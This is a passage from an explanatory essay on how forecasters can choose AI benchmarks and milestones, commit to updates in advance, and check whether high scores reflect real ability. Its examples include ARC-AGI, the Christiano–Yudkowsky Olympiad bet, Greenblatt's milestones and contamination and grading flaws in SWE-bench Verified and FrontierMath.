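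The ranking depends on eight people's quick judgements about remote possibilities, and producing it took more than 20 interviews. Nobody will know whether forecasters update the way they predicted until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Still, a forecaster can use the method for timelines by replacing extinction with "AGI by 2035". They would ask someone with a very different timeline which events would change that person's mind, discard the nearly certain and nearly impossible ones, and calculate the average update for the rest.

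Different people will get different rankings. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the most informative questions for people worried about AI were mostly about alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what people intend. For the sceptics, the most informative questions were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. The sceptics generally weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but would update on real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

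### How a system could pass without the ability

In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page collection of stories, aphorisms and imagined conversations written by a computer program called Racter. Anyone whose milestone for machine intelligence was "a computer writes a published book" would have had to accept that the milestone had been reached. But the prose barely made sense, and the book attracted interest mainly because a computer had written it.

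Milestones of the form "an AI does X for the first time" are especially vulnerable to this, since a single fluke or stunt is enough to meet them. Benchmarks with many tasks are less vulnerable to flukes. But to make scoring cheap and consistent, designers usually choose short tasks with fixed rules and put everything a system needs to know in the question, which also makes shortcuts easier. Chess programs, for example, could win by searching through possible moves.

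A forecaster can test a benchmark by imagining the least impressive system that could pass it. If learning that this system exists wouldn't shorten their timeline, they need a harder task or a stricter passing rule. For example, a program that only corrects spelling mistakes could pass "An AI contributes to an open-source software project," but not "An AI resolves half of a random sample of the project's open issues, and the maintainers accept its code."

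### ARC-AGI and the argument from a low bar

The researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to make shortcuts difficult. Its puzzles are meant to be new to the solver and need almost no outside knowledge, so memorised facts help little. The first two editions use coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 uses simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People find the puzzles easy, but AI systems at first scored close to zero on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

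Some people with long timelines think a benchmark like this is useful mainly when AI fails. Ordinary people can solve the puzzles, so a system that can't must lack something AGI would need. Passing is weaker evidence, because AGI needs much more than the ability to solve easy puzzles. Chollet similarly said in January 2025 that passing the first edition would show that a system had some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but not that it was close to human intelligence.

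Critics reply that designers pick these puzzles because AI fails them, which would make a low score weak evidence about AI's general ability. Results on puzzles about abstract shapes are also hard to generalize to office work or research, unless one is confident that both depend on the same skill.

I think the critics are right that selection weakens the evidence from a low first score, but it also weakens the evidence from a rapid rise afterwards. The pupil would probably do better on a second set of questions even without learning anything, and a new AI model may similarly do better on puzzles chosen for an older model's weaknesses.

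In the latest results, models have mostly cleared the low bar. The score for the first edition comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the other scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Edition | Score | System |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Fields Model, a competition entry by Yi-Chia Chen, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
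| ARC-AGI-3, with the developer's own memory tools | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the benchmark in March, people could solve every game and the best AI score was 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026). In May, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then raised the record to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory tools.

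These numbers illustrate a gap in the low-bar argument. The 0.26% score in March was excellent evidence that AGI had not already arrived, but much weaker evidence about how long AI would go on failing, which is what matters for a timeline. A forecaster who lengthened their timeline in March because of the low score should have reversed at least that change by September.

Some of the early failure also came from how the test was run. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both set-ups, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard one. A forecaster who had chosen 85% as the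 threshold would see AI pass with the two settings enabled and fail without them.

The benchmark did test at least one prediction that people could disagree about. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with OpenAI's tools, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Anyone whose long timeline rested on AI learning slowly in unfamiliar settings has a reason to shorten it.

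It is less clear that a high score requires general ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran on limited hardware without internet access and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It used an openly available language model and did not train on the test games. Its agents made short series of moves to test guesses about each game's rules, and recorded in files what they had confirmed and ruled out. Frieder credits the scores to many complementary design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough.

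That could be good evidence of generality, since the system learned each game as it played. But people also did a lot of engineering for this kind of test. Faisal reports a more striking case on ARC-AGI-2, where a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set of puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 16.53% for the runner-up. The two sets of puzzles aren't strictly comparable, but a forecaster would hardly shorten their AGI timeline because of such a small model.

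ARC-AGI-3 also covers only part of what most definitions of AGI require. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Games that start without instructions are a reasonable test of part of that. They are a much poorer test of whether AI can outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel requires, because they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and involve no specialist knowledge, colleagues or months-long projects. ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

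In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was a good choice for a forecaster who was unsure how soon AI would learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently, because the result was uncertain and came within months. But it was a poor choice for someone who already expected rapid progress on puzzles and doubted that puzzles had much to do with jobs.

### Milestones closer to real work

A benchmark can cover more of AGI by using work that people already pay for or need done. An AI could attempt a random sample of jobs from a freelance marketplace, and the customers would decide whether to accept the results. It could also work on open issues in software projects, as in the earlier example. These tests are harder to pass by a shortcut, and a forecaster can make them more demanding by raising the required success rate or choosing longer jobs.

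On a benchmark of newly posted jobs, the success rate could stay flat or even fall while AI improves. Once AI can do a certain kind of job cheaply, people stop posting it, and the jobs that remain are the ones AI can't do. Using a fixed sample of today's jobs would keep the difficulty constant, but the original customers wouldn't be there to judge the work, and the solutions might later turn up in training data.

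Counting how many people AI has replaced in a given job avoids artificial tasks. But firms may be slow to reorganise even when AI can do the work, or an overenthusiastic manager may replace people too soon. The job will probably also change as AI takes over parts of it.

Realistic tests also tend to give their results late. If the milestone is "an AI does a remote office job for a year without special help", AI must be good enough for the job at least a year before anyone can count a pass. On a short timeline, AGI could arrive before that result. A milestone's rules can add further delay, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait does. A forecaster who must make a decision in 2028 needs a result by then, even if a later one would be more convincing.

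METR's month-long research projects are a reasonable compromise. They are long enough to test planning and recovery from mistakes, and short enough to produce a result well before most forecasters expect AGI. They would still cover only research, and a fair comparison with humans would require skilled people to spend a month on each project.

ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones. That is closer to what some people with long timelines think AI lacks. Whether it will be decisive for them depends partly on the score they expect. If Ana and Carla both expect AI to pass within a year, they need a different test. If Carla expects AI to fail for a decade because she thinks it can't invent, the benchmark is worth betting on.

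## Writing down the threshold and the update in advance

Once a forecaster has chosen a benchmark, the next step is to write down the threshold and the updates before anyone runs the test.

### What a commitment should contain

Even careful forecasters write predictions that turn out hard to score. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems, and Cotra decided the prediction had clearly failed. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the outcome was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

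A usable commitment states:

- the exact task, and how the testers will choose examples of it
- the conditions, such as the time limit, the budget and how much help people may give
- the deadline
- who judges the result, and what happens if nobody runs the test or publishes the score
- the forecaster's probability of success
- the forecaster's new timeline after a success, a failure and a near miss

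Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. They draw 20 month-long research projects at random from a list supplied by several laboratories. An AI must complete at least half of them by the end of 2028, without human help and at a cost of no more than a researcher's pay. Three outside researchers will judge the work without knowing who did it. If nobody has run the test by then, the forecaster will make no update. They then fill in a table.

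| Projects completed | Chance, if someone runs the test | Probability of AGI by 2035 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more (success) | 30% | 50% |
| 6 to 9 (near miss) | 20% | 30% |
| 5 or fewer (failure) | 50% | 18% |

The probabilities in the last column, weighted by the chances, average 30%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. If the forecaster thought a failure shouldn't lower their probability below 25%, they would have to cut the 50% in the top row to about 38% or change one of the other numbers.

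### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. In November 2021 they looked for a question that would resolve reasonably soon and on which their views implied different answers. They struggled to find one, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In February 2022 Christiano published the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, along with the updates he would make if he lost.

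They took most of the conditions, including the time limits, from an existing contest, the IMO Grand Challenge. That contest also required developers to release their AI as open source before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

If an AI won gold, Christiano expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) He also expected to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump to vastly superhuman AI, from 30% to about 50%. He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest progress depends more on where people put engineering effort and less on the smooth gains from making models bigger.

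Christiano also wrote down what a gold medal would not show. He saw the bet mostly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought the result would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It would hardly test whether to extrapolate trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also would not test his view that progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

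Christiano would not update on a silver or bronze medal. He thought those results were much more likely, perhaps 20%, and said Yudkowsky would deserve no credit for them unless he predicted them beforehand. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, Christiano would update in the same direction, but the update would be "somewhat more limited".

### Checking Christiano's numbers

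Bayes' rule in odds form shows how strong Christiano thought the evidence would be. Going from 25% to 40% changes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. Going from 30% to 50% changes them from 3:7 to 1:1, a ratio of about 2.3.

Christiano didn't state what he would believe if no AI won gold, but it follows from his other numbers. His 25% must equal 0.08 × 40% plus 0.92 times the probability after a failure, so that probability is about 23.7%. The same calculation for a hard takeoff gives 28.3%.

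| Forecast | February 2022 | After a gold | Likelihood ratio | After no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2 | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

So Christiano was committed to a rise of 15 points or a fall of 1.3. These unequal updates are coherent because he thought the fall was 11.5 times as likely. His numbers also imply that he gave AI a 12.8% chance of winning gold by 2025 if transformative AI was coming by 2040, and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't.

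Other forecasters couldn't simply adopt his update. One commenter found a public prediction market with gold at 58% and bet it down to 40%. A forecaster who gave gold a 50% chance, and also wanted to move from 25% to 40% if it happened, would have had to drop to 10% if it didn't.

The rule for silver medals is harder to make coherent. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, which was silver-medal standard, with a year of the bet still to run. Suppose this raised Christiano's chance of a gold in 2025 to 50%. If he still planned to end at 40% after a gold and 23.7% otherwise, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should already have risen to about 32%. Not updating on a silver medal makes sense in the final year, but not in an earlier year if the medal makes gold much more likely the next year, so a commitment that runs for several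 years needs a rule for both cases.

### What a won bet is worth

Christiano said that a gold medal for an AI would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so if an AI won gold, an onlooker who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. One bit is one doubling. If no AI won gold, the onlooker should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Christiano gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. That is about 0.13 bits.

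Each man expected a small gain. Yudkowsky's average gain, by his own probabilities, was 0.16 × 1 bit minus 0.84 × 0.13 bits, or about 0.05 bits. Christiano's, by his own probabilities, was about 0.04 bits. Either would have needed 20 or more independent bets like this one to expect a one-bit lead, and Christiano wrote that he would have liked a bigger portfolio.

A forecaster who wants more credit for being right has to risk losing more for being wrong. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a doubling if an AI won gold, so he asked for a higher number in advance. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.44 if none did. Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" didn't specify an exact probability, so Christiano announced that he would treat it as exactly 16%.

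Some readers thought even one bit was far too much. One would have given Yudkowsky only about 1.05 times Christiano's weight after a gold, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice about doubling into a footnote. He replied that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, while onlookers wanted to know whose model of AI was right. Onlookers also had other evidence about both men, which wasn't independent of the bet.

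The critics seem right about this. A doubling is the correct update between two fixed sets of predictions, but a person's view of AI doesn't determine the probability they give to an Olympiad medal. Another commenter would have taken Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons, and thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. A gold medal was therefore better evidence against Christiano's intuition about theorem proving than for Yudkowsky's theory of how AI would develop.

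### How the bet ended

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that its AI had solved five of that year's six IMO problems. In its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI reported that its model scored 35 out of 42 and produced no solution to problem 6. Google used an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think system, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Both systems were large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose kind behind chatbots, whereas AlphaProof could only do mathematics.

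OpenAI's model was an unreleased experiment, so it would have failed the Grand Challenge's open-source rule. Yudkowsky had rejected that rule in advance, so nobody had to argue about it, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

Christiano had also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, which under his selection rules was problem 6 in 2025. No AI solved it. He had promised a "somewhat more limited" update for this outcome, a gold in one year out of four without the hardest problem. He hadn't said how large that update would be, so his commitment implies only that his probability of transformative AI by 2040 should have ended up between 25% and 40%, if nothing else had changed. But a great deal else had changed, and by November 2026 he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

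In 2022, a commenter who had set olympiad problems foresaw almost exactly this score. The commenter said that at the 2015 Olympiad, a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6, which was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Problem 6 was in combinatorics again in 2025. If more people had taken the comment seriously, they might have written a threshold that depended less on which problems the organisers chose.

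After Christiano conceded, one reader had lost track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement. Writing a sentence or two of reasons beside the probabilities would help prevent this.

### Burnham's forecast of what a medal would mean

Just before the 2025 Olympiad, Greg Burnham wrote an essay for Epoch AI on how to interpret the possible results. He warned that medals are a "fickle metric" because the cut-off for gold depends only on how well the human contestants do. In three of the previous ten years, full marks on four problems were enough for gold; in the others, it took five. AlphaProof's four solutions in 2024 could have won gold in a year with a lower cut-off.

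Burnham cared more about how an AI solved the problems. AlphaProof's most impressive success in 2024 was a problem that almost no human contestant solved. But its proof was a long, tedious series of cases that applied the given condition over and over, and Burnham doubted that this method would help with most interesting mathematics. He wanted to see creativity, which would suggest that AI could go beyond what it had seen in training and perhaps make discoveries in other fields. To help tell creative proofs from tedious ones, he proposed comparing AI proofs with the solutions the organisers prepare for their graders. The organisers' guide gives seven solutions to that 2024 problem, none of them like AlphaProof's.

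| Result in 2025 | Burnham's probability | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | Probably little, since it could grind through most problems |
| An LLM solves at least three problems | 60% | LLMs are getting better at proofs |
| AlphaProof shows real creativity | 5% | New ground |
| An LLM shows creativity, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | At least a leap in writing proofs, and much more if the solution is creative |

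Google's winning system was an LLM, so the forecast about AlphaProof went untested. Burnham had allowed for this by making those odds conditional on Google releasing a result.

The LLMs solved problem 3, so the event in the last row happened, though Burnham had given it a 5% chance. Yet in August he published *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025). He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, and Burnham thought another problem from that year, rated 35, required creativity. The 2025 Olympiad had no problems in that range, so the results couldn't show whether LLMs had caught up with AlphaProof or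 become creative.

Burnham had written that a solution to problem 3 would be a leap forward in writing proofs, but when one came he called the progress incremental. He had good reason to revise his view. Problem 3 is usually one of the two hardest, but in 2025 it was rated only medium difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved it in one set of tests when allowed four attempts, each the best of 32 candidate answers. Burnham had also insisted beforehand that one would have to look at the particular problems.

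He mistakenly used a problem's position on the paper as a proxy for its difficulty. He could have avoided this with the threshold "An LLM solves a problem that Chen rates 35 or higher." The LLMs did not meet that threshold in 2025, but because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, their failure would have ruled out only very rapid progress.

Burnham did find something new in the results: the LLMs' reliability. They had one submission each and produced five proofs without a logical gap, even though no program could check proofs written in ordinary language. If AI can learn to meet a standard that people recognise but can't easily automate, that matters well beyond mathematics. His list of outcomes had no row for reliability. It also didn't cover AGI dates, so a reader who accepted all of it would still have had to decide how far to move their timeline.

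### Working backwards from an AGI date

Some forecasters give a date for AGI but no earlier milestones. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. If the company published nothing else, outsiders would have to wait until 2027 to find out whether it was right. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to work out which milestones would have to come first.

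Greenblatt started from *AI 2027*, the short-timeline scenario, in which AI of roughly the required ability arrives in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025, real AI progress had reached about the scenario's level for June 2025. The remaining 27 months of the scenario had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so every step had to take about 60% as long as in the scenario. He then dated the steps, assuming steady progress with no sudden breakthrough.

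| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research and development |
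| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thought this very unlikely and gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March 2026. In reply to a comment, he noted that the milestones required the length of tasks AI can do to double in less than a month, while he expected doubling to take about five and a half months.

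Greenblatt also wrote down how he would update. If the June milestones arrived on time, he would raise his 6% to about 15%, and his median for powerful AI would be the start of 2031. If 2026 went as he expected, his timeline would lengthen slightly, and Anthropic should admit that its forecast was wrong. If engineers became, say, 2.5 times as fast by the end of the year, he would shorten his timeline and Anthropic should lengthen its own, because this would be faster than he expected but much too slow for Anthropic's date.

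Greenblatt noted that his updates for the whole year respected conservation of expected evidence, but his numbers for June are harder to reconcile with it. He didn't say how likely the June milestones were, so suppose he gave them a 5% chance. Futures in which they were met would then contribute only 0.75 percentage points (5% of 15%) to his 6%, and missing the milestones would lower the 6% only to about 5.5%. He did think powerful AI by early 2027 would probably need a breakthrough, so these numbers make sense if he also thought the breakthrough could come after June. A forecaster who found such a late breakthrough implausible would have to lower the 6% or raise the 15%.

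### How the milestones turned out

Greenblatt revised his own timeline within months. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April 2026, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The likelihood ratio is roughly 2, about the same as the update Christiano had planned for a gold medal. Because Greenblatt had published numbers, he could also say where he had gone wrong. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100.

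On those easily checked tasks, Greenblatt estimated that by March AI could succeed half the time on projects that would take a person between a month and several years. Someone whose milestone for September was "AI completes software projects that take many months" might have counted it as reached six months early. But Greenblatt had specified engineering tasks sampled at random from the company's own work, and he thought AI's time horizon on those was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

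The speed-up milestones were harder to score, because Greenblatt hadn't said how to measure the speed-up. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) collects several estimates. A METR study found that AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought its method biased the figures downwards. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for all the labour in AI research and development, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median for coding was 2. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April. By that survey, Anthropic had passed the June milestone of "almost 3 times" two months early, but every other estimate was well below it. A forecaster who chose among these measures after seeing them could have reached either conclusion.

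For powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, events from October 2025 onwards had to move about 1.6 times as fast overall as in *AI 2027*. Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, so it would have had to more than double.

An outside group has since found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Greenblatt had guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If AI's help to engineers explained the whole doubling, Anthropic would be well past his September milestone, but more computing power could explain much of the speedup.

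Anthropic's date hasn't passed yet. Greenblatt said he would consider the forecast clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, remote scientific research or most remote office work. The February milestone, at which AI takes over AI research, still looked like an ambition in October 2026, when *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described "closing the loop" on self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan.

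Anthropic's chief executive has used looser wording. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the trend linking computing power to ability continues for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Amodei gave no probability or milestones, so the newer forecast will still stand if early 2027 passes without powerful AI.

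## Checking that a high score is real

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A forecaster who had picked 80% as a threshold would have seen AI pass it by February 2026. In the same announcement, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had put together in 2024, and asked other developers to do the same.

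Each of the benchmark's 500 problems starts from an issue, which is a reported fault or request that a programmer later dealt with. The AI gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change, called a patch, that has to pass tests the AI can't see. A high score could be misleading because the AI had already seen the fix, its developer had trained it for this kind of problem, the tests were wrong, or the developer published only its best run. Leaked answers are worth checking for first, since they can make a score worthless even if everyone involved was honest and careful.

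### Leaked answers

Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code, and the projects behind SWE-bench Verified are public and popular. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, so their fixes had been online for years before developers trained the models now being tested.

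OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only a problem's ID.

A high score is also suspect when a system solves problems it shouldn't be able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, a popular web framework, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score.

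A model that recalls an answer might have solved the problem without it, so these tests can't measure how many points contamination adds. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured this by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, changed the order of functions, and rewrote the code near each fault without changing what it did. They also renamed files and functions throughout, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them the most.

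To test whether the disguise had simply made the problems harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to problems that had appeared after the models' release. The models needed more steps to solve these, but solved about as many as they did without the disguise. This is good evidence that familiarity accounted for most of the drop on the older problems. If the best system of February 2026 had depended on familiarity to the same extent, its score would have fallen from 80.9% to between 66.5% and 74.9% on disguised code, below the forecaster's threshold. This estimate is rough because three of the four models tested were small or fast versions, and the strongest systems may depend on familiarity more or less than they do.

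Familiarity isn't always a flaw. A programmer who knows Django well also finds the right file sooner, and someone who wants help with Django benefits from the AI knowing it. But the AI would lose this advantage in a company's private code, where most programmers work.

Some benchmark questions give away their answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual review in which about a third of successful SWE-bench patches had solutions in the issue text or comments. Brand and Denain don't count this as a defect, because real bug reports often suggest a fix. Such hints are acceptable if the milestone is handling bug reports as people write them, but not if it is working out the repair alone.

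Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could fill in hidden parts of MMLU questions, and flagged an average of 72.5% of the sampled questions as memorised. The method also counts partial matches, so the models may have guessed some of the hidden parts.

Forecasters can't usually run such experiments, but they can look for a score on problems newer than the model, or for a developer's own screening. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on a coding benchmark of the same name, reports that Anthropic's headline figures at the release of Claude Opus 4.7 excluded SWE-bench problems that showed signs of memorisation. The paper also compares passing patches on its own benchmark with the original fixes and finds too little overlap for word-for-word recall.

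### Training for the test

Keeping a test private stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model's developer can still train it on very similar problems, even without knowing the test. Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, points out on an Epoch AI podcast that someone at an AI lab might happen to buy practice tasks that closely resemble a hidden benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified covers so little of software engineering that a developer could raise a system's score a long way by training it on small Python repairs, without making it any better at designing software or working out what a vague request means. Brand and Denain report that the benchmark's problems come from twelve projects, with nearly half from Django. About 87% of the problems are bug fixes, and the engineers who reviewed the benchmark thought an experienced programmer would need less than an hour for around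 90% of them.

Sometimes a model's developer has access to the test questions. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2.0%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know OpenAI was involved.

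Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them. It has since said that it should have been more open with contributors.

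OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if it kept to that agreement, seeing a test can help a developer in other ways. The developer learns which topics and kinds of answer to expect, and can compare several versions of a model on the real questions and release the one that does best.

Withheld solutions make it possible to check for an unfair advantage. In Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for testing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped. But with only eight problems solved, a modest advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison also can't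 detect training on problems in the same style, because that would help equally with both groups.

To detect narrow optimisation, a forecaster needs a second test of the same ability that developers have less reason to care about. Burnham's example is Epoch AI's set of chess puzzles. A general reasoner that can solve extremely hard mathematics problems should also be able to solve chess puzzles, but models have made only halting progress on them. Burnham would like such tests to stay moderately secret, and thinks ARC-AGI attracted so much attention that developers began to target it. If scores rise on the famous test but not on the obscure one, narrow optimisation is a likely reason, though the second test may also require a skill that the first doesn't.

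### Faulty grading

Tests can reject good work or accept bad work, and SWE-bench Verified has done both.

Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty. They found 85 problems, or 17% of the total, that none of the five best submissions at the time had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 invalid, mostly because the problem was unclear or its tests were too restrictive. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to problems that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

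Eight months later, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required details that a correct patch could do without. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so any patch that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listing now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

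A system that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. It could score a little higher by guessing a project's conventions, but a score well above 84% should make a forecaster suspect memorisation.

The tests also accept patches that people wouldn't. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 of the original human patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The projects had accepted all 47 human patches at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were.

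Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automatic tests did. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

This doesn't prove that AI was incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their patches after a review. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found some evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, but it largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

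METR found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one of the 27 issues it checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's results, because OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct patch, not whether it had. Many faulty tests may never have been run on a patch that was otherwise good enough. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, where faults are more likely.

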